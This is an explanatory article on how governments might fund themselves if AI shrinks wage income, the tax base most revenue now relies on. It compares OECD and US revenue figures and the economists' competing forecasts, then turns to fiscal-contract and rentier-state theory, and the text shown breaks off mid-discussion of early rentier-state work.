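# State fiscal capacity when labor income stops being the tax base

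## How governments raise money now, and how much of it comes from work

Fiscal capacity is a state's ability to raise the revenue it needs, given its laws, its administration and what there is to tax. In rich countries it depends heavily on paid work. Personal income taxes and social security contributions bring in about half of all tax revenue, and most of that money comes from wages. Artificial intelligence may weaken this base. If machines and software take over paid work, income will shift from workers to business owners, and governments usually collect less from a dollar of profit than from a dollar of wages. Economists disagree about how far this shift will go and how much revenue governments would lose. Political scientists have an older concern, based on the study of oil states, that a government that doesn't depend on its citizens' earnings may also be able to ignore its citizens.

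Both debates depend on how much governments now raise from work, and the figures in circulation differ by more than they should.

### The main taxes

Personal income tax falls on what individuals receive in a year, mainly wages but also dividends, interest, rent, pensions and, in many countries, capital gains (the profit from selling an asset for more than it cost). Social security contributions, which Americans call payroll taxes, are compulsory payments that workers and employers make on wages to fund pensions and other benefits. Corporate income tax falls on company profits. Value added tax (VAT) is a tax on consumption. Each firm in a supply chain pays it on the value the firm adds, and the final buyer bears the total in the price. Property taxes, customs duties and excises on goods such as fuel and tobacco supply most of the remaining tax revenue. States also have non-tax revenue, such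 as oil royalties, foreign aid and returns on public assets, which tax statistics leave out.

The standard comparison comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 members are mostly rich countries. As of early December 2026, the latest edition of its *Revenue Statistics* is from 2025, with final figures for 2023 and provisional ones for 2024. *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025) reports that the average tax-to-GDP ratio (tax revenue as a percentage of the value of everything a country produces in a year) was 33.7 percent in 2023 and a record 34.1 percent in 2024. The averages are unweighted, so Luxembourg counts for as much as the United States. The table gives the 2023 mix for the average member and for four countries that raise money in very different ways.

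| | Tax revenue, % of GDP | Personal income tax, % of tax revenue | Social security contributions, % | Corporate tax, % | VAT, % | Everything else, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD average | 33.7 | 23.7 | 25.5 | 11.9 | 20.5 | 18.5 |
| United States | 25.6 | 40.0 | 23.5 | 8.6 | 0.0 | 28.0 |
| Germany | 37.3 | 26.4 | 38.4 | 6.0 | 18.5 | 10.7 |
| Denmark | 44.0 | 57.2 | 0.2 | 8.4 | 20.8 | 13.4 |
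| Chile | 20.6 | 9.3 | 5.6 | 25.3 | 41.6 | 18.1 |

Denmark and Germany both run expensive welfare states, but Denmark funds its own mostly through personal income tax and collects almost no social security contributions, while these contributions are Germany's largest source of revenue. The United States is the only OECD member without a VAT, so it lacks a broad consumption tax to rely on if wages shrank. Chile gets only 15 percent of its revenue from personal income tax and social security contributions combined, so a collapse in wages there would reduce revenue mainly because people would buy less and pay less consumption tax.

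Chile's pattern is closer to that of poorer countries. According to the OECD's *Tax revenue context*, middle- and low-income countries get over half of their tax revenue, on average, from goods and services. They also collect less tax overall, at 19 percent of GDP in middle-income countries and 13 percent in low-income ones, compared with 31 percent in high-income countries. Losing the wage tax base is mostly a concern for rich countries.

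### How much of this is tax on work

The "about half" figure comes from adding the OECD averages for income tax and contributions, which gives 49 percent. This overstates dependence on work because people also pay income tax on pensions and rent, and those payments would not stop if wages fell next year.

Governments report personal income tax as roughly one line, so until recently nobody could say how big this error was across a large group of countries. *Disentangling personal income tax revenue in OECD countries*, a special feature (OECD, 2025), splits the tax by source of income for 29 members. Most of the European governments took a sample of individual tax returns, simulated the tax due on each kind of income, and scaled the result up to the whole population. Others worked from totals by tax bracket, or from the tax that employers withhold from pay.

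On average, income tax in these countries raised 8.6 percent of GDP, of which 6.0 points, or about 70 percent, came from employees' pay. Pensions and social benefits supplied 1.2 points, self-employment 0.9 and capital income 0.5. Across the OECD, income tax averages 23.7 percent of tax revenue. If the same 70 percent share applies, income tax on employees' pay provides roughly 16.5 percent of tax revenue, and adding social contributions brings the total to about 42 percent. Including the self-employed, whose income mixes pay for work with business profit, would raise it to 44 or 45 percent. This estimate is rough because the income tax breakdown covers 29 countries while the OECD average covers 38, and because some people without jobs also pay contributions, but it is a better starting point than assuming that half of tax revenue comes from work.

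The correction can be much larger for individual countries. In Denmark, income tax on employees' pay is worth 17.1 percent of GDP, or about 39 percent of all tax revenue. The uncorrected share from work is 57 percent, but that includes tax on pensions and benefits, which accounts for a quarter of Danish income tax.

Between 2022 and 2023, the self-employment share of Dutch income tax rose from 21.9 to 28.9 percent because owners of closely held businesses paid profits out to themselves ahead of a 2024 tax reform. People who own the firm they work for have some choice about when they receive income and whether it counts as labor or capital, so tax categories don't cleanly separate the two.

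These data, which run to 2023, show no sign that the labor tax base is already vanishing. Tax on employees' pay fell as a share of income tax in 19 of the 29 countries after 2011, but it rose relative to GDP in 18 of them. The OECD attributes the record tax take of 2024 to higher revenue from taxes on labor.

### The American figures: 84 percent or two-thirds?

Writers on AI and the US budget cite two different numbers for how much federal revenue comes from labor. The higher one comes from *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, a study from the research organization RAND. In it, Price and Suresh (2026) report that individual income taxes and payroll taxes made up 84 percent of federal revenue in 2024, and they describe both as collected from labor income. The 84 percent figure is correct, but the description is too broad because individual income taxes also fall on investment income.

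*The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) estimates that about three quarters of federal tax revenue comes from labor income. In its 2023 data, payroll taxes were 36 percent of revenue and income taxes were 49 percent. About a fifth of the income tax came from business and investment income, so income tax on labor was about 39 percent of revenue, which brings the total to 75 percent when added to payroll taxes. However, the paper counts retirement income as labor income. Excluding it would lower the share to about two-thirds if retirees' income supplies about a sixth of income tax.

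Monthly accounts from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), Congress's nonpartisan budget analyst, provide a rough check on the two-thirds figure. CBO's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026) puts federal receipts from October to April at $3,320 billion, of which income and payroll taxes made up 85 percent. Withheld taxes, which mainly come from employers' payrolls, were $2,228 billion, or 67 percent of receipts. The match with two-thirds is partly luck, because withholding includes some tax on pensions and is not reduced for later refunds, and the period includes the April filing season. Even so, the share that comes from work seems unlikely to be anywhere near 84 percent.

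Federal revenue was $5.2 trillion in fiscal 2025, according to *Where Does Federal Tax Revenue Come From?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CBPP. The gap between 84 percent and two-thirds is therefore around $900 billion a year. These figures are only federal. States and localities rely more on sales and property taxes, which is why income tax and contributions come to 63.5 percent in the OECD's table for all levels of American government.

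Most households pay for what they buy out of their wages, as Price and Suresh point out, so a large loss of jobs would also cut business receipts and the taxes on them. The share of revenue that comes directly from pay is therefore a lower bound on the share at risk.

### Labor share and capital share

The labor share is the part of national income paid for work, as wages, benefits and the work income of the self-employed. The capital share is the rest, which goes to owners of businesses, property and other assets. If a café has $100,000 left after paying its suppliers, and $60,000 goes to staff and $40,000 to the owner, the landlord and the bank, the labor share is 60 percent and the capital share is 40 percent. If the owner also works behind the counter, part of that $40,000 is pay for work, and statisticians have to estimate how much.

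Published labor shares disagree because they rely on guesses of this kind and treat worn-out equipment and taxes on production differently, so anyone who quotes one needs to say which measure it is. ITIF (2026), a technology-policy think tank, puts the US labor share between 57 and 64 percent for most of the period from the 1950s to 2023. *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, by DiSalvo and York, describes an official series that fell from nearly two-thirds to about half, but argues that the series is misleading and estimates that capital takes 17 to 24 percent of gross income.

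### Why wages usually bear more tax

The effective tax rate is the tax actually paid, after deductions, deferral and exemptions, divided by the income it falls on. It is fairly easy to see for wages. The Irish Times' *Taxes on wages hit 10-year high across OECD countries* (2026) reports that across the OECD in 2025, income tax and contributions averaged 35.1 percent of the cost of employing a single worker on the average wage. For capital, the statutory rate can be a poor guide to the effective rate. An investor whose shares rise by $100,000, and who sells none of them, typically owes nothing on the gain that year.

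News coverage often compares the top US rates on labor income (37 percent), corporate profit (21 percent) and long-term capital gains (23.8 percent), as Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) does. This comparison oversimplifies the gap, because the same profit can be taxed twice. The corporate tax takes $21 from $100 of profit. If the shareholder then pays 23.8 percent on the remaining $79, that takes about $19 more, bringing the total close to 40 percent. The Cato Institute's *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth* makes this argument and adds that average rates on labor and capital are also similar, at roughly half the top rate. Cato, a libertarian think tank, is right about the top rates, but its claim about averages is more doubtful because much capital income is not taxed in full at both levels.

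The return on an investment can be divided into two parts. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood define the normal return as what an investor needs, allowing for risk, to make the investment. Economic rent is anything above that. Suppose investors will put $100 million into a data center only if it earns them $6 million a year. If it earns $15 million because it has no competitors, $6 million is normal return and $9 million is rent. Taxing the $9 million would not affect the decision to build, but taxing the $6 million may stop the project. Economists therefore tend to favor high taxes on rents and low taxes on normal returns, though in practice it is hard to tell a rent from the reward for a risky bet that paid off.

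US tax law already leans that way, if untidily. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, build up an effective rate on the capital income that AI might generate for the richest fifth of households:

1. For new investments that earn only the normal return, CBO estimates tax rates of about 6 percent on equipment and 21 percent on commercial buildings. Dynan and colleagues take 10 percent as a rough average.
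2. For existing assets and above-normal returns, they start with the 21 percent corporate tax. On top of it they put an effective capital gains rate of just 9 percent, because owners can put off the tax until they sell, and because heirs can reset an asset's cost to its value at the owner's death, so that nobody ever pays income tax on the earlier gain. The two together come to 28 percent.
3. They assume that half of the new income is of each kind, which gives 19 percent, and lower this to 15 percent for evasion.

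The same households pay an average tax rate of 25.9 percent on all their income, so on these assumptions a dollar that goes to capital yields 42 percent less revenue. This result depends on the even split in the third step. The rate on rents and existing assets, before evasion, is higher than 25.9 percent, so most of the gap disappears if AI profits are mostly monopoly profits. If they are mostly ordinary returns on new equipment, the gap is much wider than 42 percent.

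The same distinction explains the wider gap that Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimate between effective tax rates of around 25 percent on labor and 5 percent on equipment and software. Michel cites their estimate in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* to dispute it. The 5 percent rate is close to CBO's figure for new equipment, but it would be a bad description of the tax on capital income as a whole.

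Labor income is generally taxed more heavily than capital income outside the United States too. Many OECD countries have moved from a single schedule for all personal income to separate treatment of labor and capital. Earlier work cited by the OECD found that people with at least some capital income generally faced lower effective tax rates than people with only wages.

### Revenue in dollars and revenue relative to GDP

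Suppose an economy produces $1,000 billion, 60 percent of it goes to labor, and the effective tax rates are 30 percent on labor income and 15 percent on capital income. The government collects $240 billion, or 24 percent of GDP. If AI then raises output by a fifth and all the extra income goes to capital, labor income stays at $600 billion and capital income rises from $400 billion to $600 billion. Revenue rises to $270 billion but falls to 22.5 percent of GDP.

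The general relation is short:

revenue ÷ GDP = capital rate + (labor rate − capital rate) × labor share

At these rates, each percentage point drop in labor's share of income reduces government revenue by 0.15 percent of GDP. Revenue falls in dollar terms only if this loss exceeds the revenue gained from economic growth. In the example, where output rises by a fifth, the labor share would have to drop from 60 percent to below 33 percent. If output rose by only 2 percent, a drop to 56 percent would be enough.

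Tax-to-GDP ratios and the amount of tax collected often move in different directions, even without AI. The ratio fell in 13 OECD countries in 2024, but only three of them, Colombia, Finland and Norway, collected less money, according to OECD data. In the other ten, GDP grew faster than revenue. Ireland's ratio fell from 27.7 percent in 2010 to 21.7 percent in 2024, largely because of an exceptional jump in GDP in 2015.

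In *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*, a paper for the Budget Lab at Yale, Iselin and Nunn (2026) project that rapid AI growth would add up to $216 billion, or 3.3 percent, to federal revenue by 2030. They find that the gain would be about twice as large if labor and capital kept their 2026 shares of income.

Whether revenue is better measured in dollars or as a share of GDP depends on what it has to pay for. Existing government debt is fixed in dollars, so higher dollar revenue makes it easier to service. Much other spending grows with the economy. New American retirees' benefits follow wages, and Dynan and colleagues note that US policymakers have kept revenue roughly stable relative to GDP over long periods, along with spending outside the largest benefit programs. A government that expects to continue this pattern needs revenue that keeps pace with GDP,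 and it may fall short even if it collects a record amount in dollars. The price level also affects dollar revenue. Price and Suresh describe a case in which cheap AI pushes prices down so far that federal revenue falls in dollars even though the economy produces as much as before.

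## Two views on whether public revenue will shrink

Some expect AI to erode tax revenue just as more people need public support. Others expect displaced workers to find new jobs, as workers did after earlier waves of automation, and expect growth to add more revenue than any shift from wages to profits would take away. The two sides are often addressing different questions. Pessimists mostly have in mind machines that could do nearly any job, and they measure revenue as a share of the economy, while optimists mostly have in mind the next ten years and tend to measure revenue in dollars.

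### The case that revenue will erode

Korinek and Lockwood, two economists at the University of Virginia, give the fullest version of the pessimistic case. They write that if transformative AI arrives, which they define as machines that can do essentially all economically valuable work, traditional tax bases "may erode precisely when the need for redistribution is greatest." Job loss would cause both problems, because someone who loses a job to a machine stops paying tax on wages and may start drawing benefits.

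They concede that people may keep wanting some goods and services from other humans however capable machines become, but their argument assumes severe displacement because that is where the standard advice on taxes most needs rethinking. They also consider a later economy in which AI systems reinvest most of their output in more AI. Humans would buy little of that output, so consumption taxes would erode too.

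*When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, by Ieong, Saputra and colleagues, gives a more practical account of how revenue is lost. The paper comes from the Windfall Trust, an organization concerned with how the gains from AI are shared, and describes three ways the loss occurs. As an invented example, suppose a worker costs an employer $100,000 a year, of which $30,000 goes to the government in income tax and contributions. An AI system then takes over the job.

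- If the $100,000 becomes profit at home, and the effective tax rate on it is 15 percent, the government gets $15,000.
- If the profit goes to an AI company with its headquarters abroad, the government may get nothing from it. Ieong and colleagues think this is a reasonable assumption for most countries, given where the leading AI developers are.
- If competition forces prices down until no extra profit is left, customers gain the $100,000 as cheaper services, and no tax return records it. They will spend the savings on other things and pay consumption tax on them, but the worker used to pay consumption tax too, so this only replaces what the government has lost there. The tax on the wage is gone.

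In all three cases the government may also have to pay for the worker's income support and retraining.

Ieong and colleagues ran six scenarios for an average OECD country. Over ten years, cumulative tax revenue was roughly flat under the most favorable assumptions and 15 percent lower under the least favorable. Adding modest support for displaced workers raised the worst-case shortfall to 28 percent. They present these results as illustrations. Even their best case is flat, whereas the Budget Lab at Yale projected a gain for the United States. The difference may be partly because many leading AI companies are American, so profits that leave other countries' tax bases could end up in the American one.

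AI developers have made the pessimistic argument themselves. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a set of proposals the company calls "intentionally early and exploratory," warns that growth in profits and capital gains at the expense of wages "could erode the tax base that funds core programs like Social Security" (quoted in InvestmentNews, *OpenAI calls for taxing AI use to shore up fraying safety nets*, 2026). OpenAI suggests raising more from capital gains at the top and from corporate income, and perhaps taxing automated labor. It also wants income support and wage insurance to expand automatically once measures of job displacement pass a set limit, so spending would rise just as wage tax revenue fell. OpenAI would presumably pay some of these taxes, which suggests it is sincere, but it also sells automation and so has reasons to stress how much work its products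 will automate.

Ben Ansell, a political economist at Oxford, shares this worry but starts from spending. His discussion paper for the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, argues that the country's need for revenue will keep growing whatever AI does. IPPR's *Taxing times* lists an aging population, lower immigration, defense and the climate transition among the pressures. The projection in the title of the institute's press release, *Nearly four-fifths of Britain's rising fiscal costs will come from ageing*, runs to 2075. Ansell doesn't think Britain can meet these costs just by asking people in work to pay more. *Who pays tax after the AI revolution?* (Ansell 2026) argues that how to pay for public services if AI erodes the tax base matters far more for British politics than the tax rows now making headlines. On this account, AI could do harm without causing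 a collapse, by weakening the wage base when the state already needs more revenue from it.

### How much can taxes on work raise?

A government could respond to a shrinking wage base by raising the tax rate on wages. Korinek and Lockwood derive a limit on how much revenue this could bring in. Let *a* be the capital share, so that 1 − *a* is the labor share, and let *t* be the tax rate on labor income. Let *e* be the elasticity of labor supply, meaning that people work about *e* percent less when the fraction of pay they keep falls by 1 percent.

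1. Wages make up a fraction 1 − *a* of output, so labor-tax revenue is *t* × (1 − *a*) × output.
2. A higher tax reduces hours, which are proportional to (1 − *t*)^*e*.
3. Fewer hours mean less output, though output falls by less than hours because the machines are still there. With the capital stock fixed, output is proportional to (1 − *t*)^(*e*(1 − *a*)).
4. Revenue is therefore proportional to *t* × (1 − *t*)^(*e*(1 − *a*)). It rises with the tax rate at first, peaks, and then falls as the loss of output outweighs the higher rate. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at *t* = 1 / (1 + *e*(1 − *a*)).

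Multiplying that rate by the labor share gives the most that labor taxes can raise, as a share of output:

maximum labor-tax revenue ÷ output = (1 − *a*) / (1 + *e*(1 − *a*))

With an elasticity of 0.5, the formula gives these results:

| Capital share | Labor share | Tax rate that raises the most | Maximum revenue, % of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 83% | 33% |
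| 0.9 | 0.1 | 95% | 9.5% |

As the capital share approaches one, the maximum revenue from taxing wages goes to zero. This is almost simple arithmetic, since even a 100 percent tax couldn't take more than all wages. The formula adds an estimate of how far below the labor share the maximum lies.

Governments are far from this limit today. If taxes on work supply 42 to 45 percent of tax revenue in rich countries, they raise roughly 15 percent of GDP. By the formula, the maximum would fall to that level only if labor's share fell to about 16 percent. Governments would reach political limits much sooner. To raise 15 percent of GDP, a government needs an average tax rate on labor income of 25 percent when labor's share is 60 percent, 37.5 percent when it is 40 percent, and 75 percent when it is 20 percent.

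The result also depends on strong assumptions. Korinek and Lockwood use a Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard form that gives labor and capital fixed shares of income however much of each the economy uses. They assume logarithmic utility, under which an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. They also hold consumption taxes and the capital stock constant. If capital shrank in proportion to hours worked, the three limits would fall to about 44, 27 and 7 percent. The 50 percent in the first row is half of a smaller economy, because a 75 percent tax would halve hours worked and cut output by more than a third compared with no labor tax.

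The most a government can raise by taxing labor could fall as a share of output even while pay rises. If AI tripled output while labor's share fell from 60 to 30 percent, total labor income would still grow by half, and so would the revenue from taxing it at unchanged rates. Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge that labor earnings could rise or fall in absolute terms. They think governments would still look for other revenue, because standard measures of social welfare give weight to relative inequality.

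### The case that growth will cover the loss

ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* gives two reasons for the opposing view. First, displaced workers rarely leave the labor market for good. They move into other occupations, some of which the new technology creates, and ITIF cites industrial machinery, computers and the Internet as earlier technologies that changed work without destroying it. Second, the economy keeps growing, so the wage share would have to collapse before revenue fell.

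ITIF also sees harm in raising taxes on capital to prepare for a problem that may never arrive. Higher taxes would reduce the return on investing in AI and other advanced equipment, and would leave firms with less to spend on research. American semiconductor companies spend about 17.7 percent of their revenue on research and development, and much of that money comes from retained earnings. If ITIF is right, an early shift toward taxing capital would slow the growth that would otherwise keep revenue rising.

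The Tax Foundation, a Washington think tank that favors low rates on broad tax bases, makes a more pointed argument. Muresianu, in *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, observes that people who fear disruption have to assume that AI raises productivity. Higher productivity means higher incomes, and higher incomes mean more tax. He adds that labor's share of net income has stayed around 70 percent since 1940. (His figure is higher than ITIF's because it leaves out depreciation and taxes on production.)

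This argument is good but incomplete, because a machine has to be only slightly cheaper than a worker to replace one. If a machine does a $100,000 job for $95,000, the employer saves $5,000. The gain in productivity is small, but the whole $100,000 has moved from wages to capital. If the worker finds another job at similar pay, the economy produces more and the government is better off. If not, the government loses much of the tax on $100,000 of wages, with very little growth to offset the loss. The argument therefore depends on the earlier claim that displaced workers find comparable work.

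The Tax Foundation's evidence for that claim comes from the current American labor market. When Muresianu wrote, unemployment was 4.4 percent, and 83.7 percent of people of prime working age had a job or were looking for one. He and the foundation's president, Daniel Bunn, add in *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong* (2026) that American employers made roughly 63 million hires in 2025, against 63 million separations. They also point out that companies that blamed layoffs on AI were often in financial trouble or had hired too many people in 2021 and 2022. These figures are good evidence against the idea that mass displacement had already begun, but weaker evidence about revenue, because they don't measure what jobs pay. An accountant who loses a $100,000 job and takes one at $60,000 adds one separation and one hire to the totals, but pays much less tax.

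Bunn and Muresianu also argue that existing taxes will raise revenue from AI's gains as they appear. Profits fall under the corporate tax, and investors who sell AI shares may owe capital gains tax. Data centers pay property tax, which helped Loudoun County, Virginia, where there are many, lower the tax burden on residents in 2025. The argument has some historical support. The early United States relied on tariffs and excises because officials could collect them at ports and distilleries, and economic modernization later made it possible to tax income and consumption much more broadly. Bunn and Muresianu expect technology to keep widening the tax base. Their argument is weakest on capital gains, because American law lets investors defer or avoid much of the tax.

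### Testing ITIF's arithmetic

To find how far labor's share would have to fall before federal revenue dropped, ITIF built a small model. It starts with a labor share of 57 percent and revenue of about $4.7 trillion, or 17 percent of GDP. ITIF assumes an average tax rate of 17 percent on labor income and lets GDP grow each year at its average pace from 2004 to 2024. It then lowers the labor share a point at a time and subtracts the tax on the missing wages. Because both of the tax figures happen to be about 17 percent, the whole model reduces to one line:

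revenue = GDP × 17% × (0.43 + labor share)

At the starting share of 57 percent, the bracket equals one. Revenue falls below its starting level only when the bracket shrinks faster than GDP grows. ITIF finds that for this to happen, the labor share would have to drop from 57 percent to about 52 percent in a single year. To keep revenue down, the share would then have to continue falling, to about 21 percent by year ten. Over the past 73 years it has declined by an average of 0.1 percent a year, so ITIF says the scenario "borders on implausible."

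Reproducing these thresholds requires assuming GDP growth of about 4.5 percent a year. That is roughly twice the American economy's real growth rate in those two decades, so ITIF appears to have counted inflation as growth. At the year-ten threshold, a labor share of 21 percent, the government would still collect about $4.7 trillion, which ITIF's test counts as breaking even. But GDP in dollars would be 55 percent larger, so revenue would have fallen from 17 to 11 percent of GDP. With inflation of 2.3 percent a year, the money would also buy about a fifth less than it did at the start.

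With real growth of 2 percent a year, revenue would start to lose purchasing power by year ten if the labor share fell to 39 percent. That would still be a very large fall of almost two percentage points a year.

ITIF's other simplification biases the estimate against its own conclusion. The model subtracts all the tax on lost wages but adds no tax on the capital income that replaces them. The table shows how much this matters. Each entry is the labor share at which year-ten revenue would drop below its starting level.

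| Growth per year | No tax on the new capital income | 10 percent tax on the new capital income |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5% (in dollars) | 21% | None: revenue stays higher even with no labor income |
| 2% (after inflation) | 39% | 13% |

The two corrections roughly offset each other, but the result depends heavily on the assumed tax rate on labor. At ITIF's rate of 17 percent, wages would supply only 57 percent of federal revenue, but two-thirds is a better estimate. A rate of 20 percent would match that estimate and raise the last figure in the table from 13 to about 26 percent. Even so, federal revenue would lose purchasing power only if labor's share more than halved in ten years, so ITIF is probably right on the question it addresses.

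ITIF's model may not address the right question, because a far smaller drop in the labor share would lower revenue relative to GDP. The growth in the model is also the kind the economy has had for 20 years, and budget forecasters already count on it. As Muresianu acknowledges, the Congressional Budget Office's projections, which show large deficits, already include productivity growth of 1.5 to 1.7 percent a year, and AI might do no more than deliver that growth. In that case AI would leave the projected American deficit unchanged, and any fall in the labor share would increase it.

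### What happens when public services grow too

The European evidence is a better test of whether growth more than makes up for the lost revenue, because it includes government spending. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues' *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models economies with a private sector and tax-funded services such as health care and education, and fits the model to 2023 data for the 27 EU countries. In the model, automation means that capital takes over tasks from workers. Everyone who wants a job has one, so the optimists' central premise, that displaced workers find other work, holds. In the main version, wages also rise.

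In the benchmark scenario, capital takes over an extra 5 percent of tasks in the private sector and 2.5 percent in public services, and each newly automated task at first costs 20 percent less. Tax rates stay the same. The effect on the budget then depends on what people expect from public services as they get richer.

If public services keep up with what households want, output grows by 12 percent and the deficit widens by nearly 1 percent of value added (roughly, of GDP). Nearly all of the widening occurs because tax receipts grow more slowly than the economy, as more of the income goes to lightly taxed capital. Public services also become relatively more expensive because they need a lot of staff and wages are rising throughout the economy. This effect, known as Baumol's cost disease, adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to the deficit.

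If governments instead hold public services at their original real level, output grows by 14 percent and the deficit shrinks by 1.5 percent of value added. Growth then pays for existing commitments, as the optimists say, but people who are 14 percent richer have to accept the same hospitals and schools as before. Bastani and colleagues calculate that, between these two cases, services could grow by 7.3 percent without adding to fiscal pressure, compared with the 11.3 percent households would want.

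Other assumptions can shift the answer in either direction. Bastani and colleagues assume that cash benefits grow with the economy. If governments tied them to prices or wages, which grow more slowly, the savings would more than cover the wider deficit, but people who live on benefits would fall behind everyone else. When foreigners supply the extra capital, fiscal pressure rises even if governments hold services fixed, because income paid abroad escapes consumption tax and, under some tax rules, capital tax. This supports the Windfall Trust's concern about profits leaving the country. When services follow demand, the deficit widens more than three times as much in Slovakia and Greece as in Luxembourg and the Netherlands, mainly because these countries differ in how much more heavily they tax labor than capital.

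These amounts and the scenarios behind them are both modest. Machines take on only a few percent more of the work, far less than Korinek and Lockwood have in mind. But the scenarios show that a government's budget can become harder to balance even with growth, full employment and rising tax receipts.

### Where the two views part

The largest disagreement is about labor's share of income. If that share stays near its historical range, Korinek and Lockwood's limit and ITIF's thresholds are both far off. ITIF and the Tax Foundation rely on the fact that the share has long been stable and that new occupations followed earlier inventions. That record is less reassuring if machines can also do the new jobs, as Korinek and Lockwood's definition of transformative AI implies.

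The two views also differ on the gap between tax rates on wages and capital. Adding a 10 percent tax on the new capital income substantially changed ITIF's results, and published estimates for the United States are just as sensitive to such assumptions. Price and Suresh find federal revenue highly vulnerable when AI displaces workers, while the Budget Lab at Yale projects that revenue will rise.

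Pension funds can run short even if total revenue doesn't fall, because higher corporate tax receipts don't replace lost contributions unless lawmakers direct them to the pension fund. OpenAI's warning is about programs like pensions, while ITIF models only total revenue.

Finally, the two sides disagree about how easily governments could tax something else. Ieong and colleagues warn that countries that wait for proof of mass displacement may be left with austerity, inflation, capital controls or default. Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026) offers more hope for acting late, at least in the United States, where Congress overcame its divisions to pass the bank bailout of 2008 and the pandemic relief of 2020. Ansell's experience in Britain suggests that acting early is hard. His proposal to tax the wealthiest working pensioners slightly more drew attacks from a leading opposition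 politician and newspaper columnists, while his ideas for replacing an eroded tax base went largely unnoticed. The two sides do share some views on what to tax. Korinek and Lockwood would tax consumption first, and Muresianu wants the United States to adopt a VAT whether or not AI proves transformative.

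## Two views on whether a state living on rents still answers to its citizens

Suppose a government replaces the wage taxes it loses to AI by taxing the profits of AI companies, or by owning shares in them and spending the dividends. Even if this revenue covered the whole budget, many political scientists would still worry about the country's citizens. A government that needs its citizens' money has to keep them fairly content, and this one could manage without their money. Others reply that elections, courts and parties keep a government answerable wherever its revenue comes from, and that revenue from sources other than citizens can even help a democracy last.

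Most of this debate predates the worry about AI. It grew out of the history of Europe, where rulers were usually short of money, and of the twentieth-century oil states, whose rulers often had enough.

### Why rulers bargain with taxpayers

The fiscal contract is the idea that rulers grant citizens a say in government in return for their taxes, though the word "contract" makes the exchange sound more voluntary than it was. In "War Making and State Making as Organized Crime", the sociologist Tilly (1985) compares early European governments to protection rackets. Kings wanted to win wars, so they took money, food and men from the people they controlled. When ordinary people resisted vigorously, rulers made concessions, such as guarantees of rights, representative assemblies and courts of appeal, that limited what later rulers could do.

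Until the sixteenth century, the English expected their kings to live on income from royal property and to levy taxes only for war. War then pushed taxes up, and they rarely came back down. While Britain fought Napoleon, its taxes rose from 15 to 24 percent of national income. Tilly contrasts this history with that of many states that became independent in the twentieth century and got their weapons and training from a foreign patron. Their armies had less need to bargain with anyone at home and often overshadowed every other organization in the country.

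The political scientist Margaret Levi puts more weight on the cost of collecting taxes. *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988) assumes that rulers take as much as they can, given their bargaining power and the expense of assessing people and making them pay. Forcing everyone to pay is expensive. Levi's *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs* (2019) describes a cheaper arrangement, "quasi-voluntary" compliance, in which the law requires people to pay but most do so because they trust the government and feel they ought to. They keep paying if the government keeps its promises, follows fair procedures and catches cheats. A ruler who wants revenue without the expense of forcing everyone to pay therefore has a reason to govern decently.

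Levi applies similar reasoning to soldiers. In the world wars, English-speaking Canadians volunteered in high numbers while French speakers resisted, partly because they thought the federal government had broken its promises on bilingual education. They also worried that officers would give orders only in English, which not all French speakers spoke. A state needs more than money from its people, and they can withhold the other things it needs too.

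Bates and Lien (1985), in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*, model the bargain formally. They ask whose wishes a government will follow if it cares only about revenue, and find that citizens get better bargains as their assets become more mobile. An invented example shows why. In a small kingdom, landowners hold fields worth £1,000, merchants hold goods and coin worth £1,000, and the king taxes all property at 20 percent. The landowners want a war that would win them new land, the merchants want peace, and the king has no preference of his own.

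1. If the king goes to war, the merchants ship or hide £400 of their property. He collects £120 from them and £200 from the landowners, £320 in all.
2. If he keeps the peace, the merchants leave £900 where he can tax it. He collects £180 from them. The landowners are unhappy, but they can't take their fields abroad, so they still pay £200. The total is £380.
3. The king chooses peace, because pleasing the merchants is worth £60 to him and pleasing the landowners is worth nothing.

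In general:

value of a concession = tax rate × property that the concession keeps within the ruler's reach

For land, the last term is zero. The merchants win even though they pay less tax than the landowners, because influence comes from what people could withhold. This differs from the popular idea that whoever pays gets a say. The merchants would probably also get a lower tax rate, since raising their rate drives property away, unlike raising the rate on land.

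Bates and Lien had the rise of Western Europe's parliaments in mind, but they say the model also explains the limits of democracy. Some parts of the private sector can gain control over policy while everyone else has none. Silve takes up the same point in *Democratic spillovers*, arguing that democratization happened only where assemblies represented the owners of the more mobile asset. In Latin America, where a few people held most of the wealth, legal reforms mainly favored established firms and multinationals.

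The model implies that wage earners have less bargaining power than the term "fiscal contract" suggests. Their employers withhold tax before paying them, and most can't easily move their jobs to another country. A surgeon who could emigrate has some leverage, but a bus driver has very little. AI profits may be much easier to move, as Ieong and colleagues assumed. If such profits became the main tax base, a revenue-seeking government would still have to bargain, but with the owners of AI companies.

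### States that don't have to ask

Oil in the ground can't move, and in most exporting countries the state owns it. A government with enough oil has little reason to bargain with its people over taxes.

Early twentieth-century economists used "rentier state" for European countries that lent money abroad. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, credits the economist Hossein Mahdavy with the current meaning, a state that receives substantial rents from foreign individuals, companies or governments. "Rent" in this literature usually means income from owning something, such as an oil field or a canal, whereas economists define it more narrowly as a return above the normal one. Mahdavy's 1970 study of Iran treats the early 1950s as a turning point, after which oil money changed how the economy grew and let the government spend heavily without heavy taxation. Mahdavy focused mainly on economic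 development, but saw that such a government gains an unusual independence from its people.

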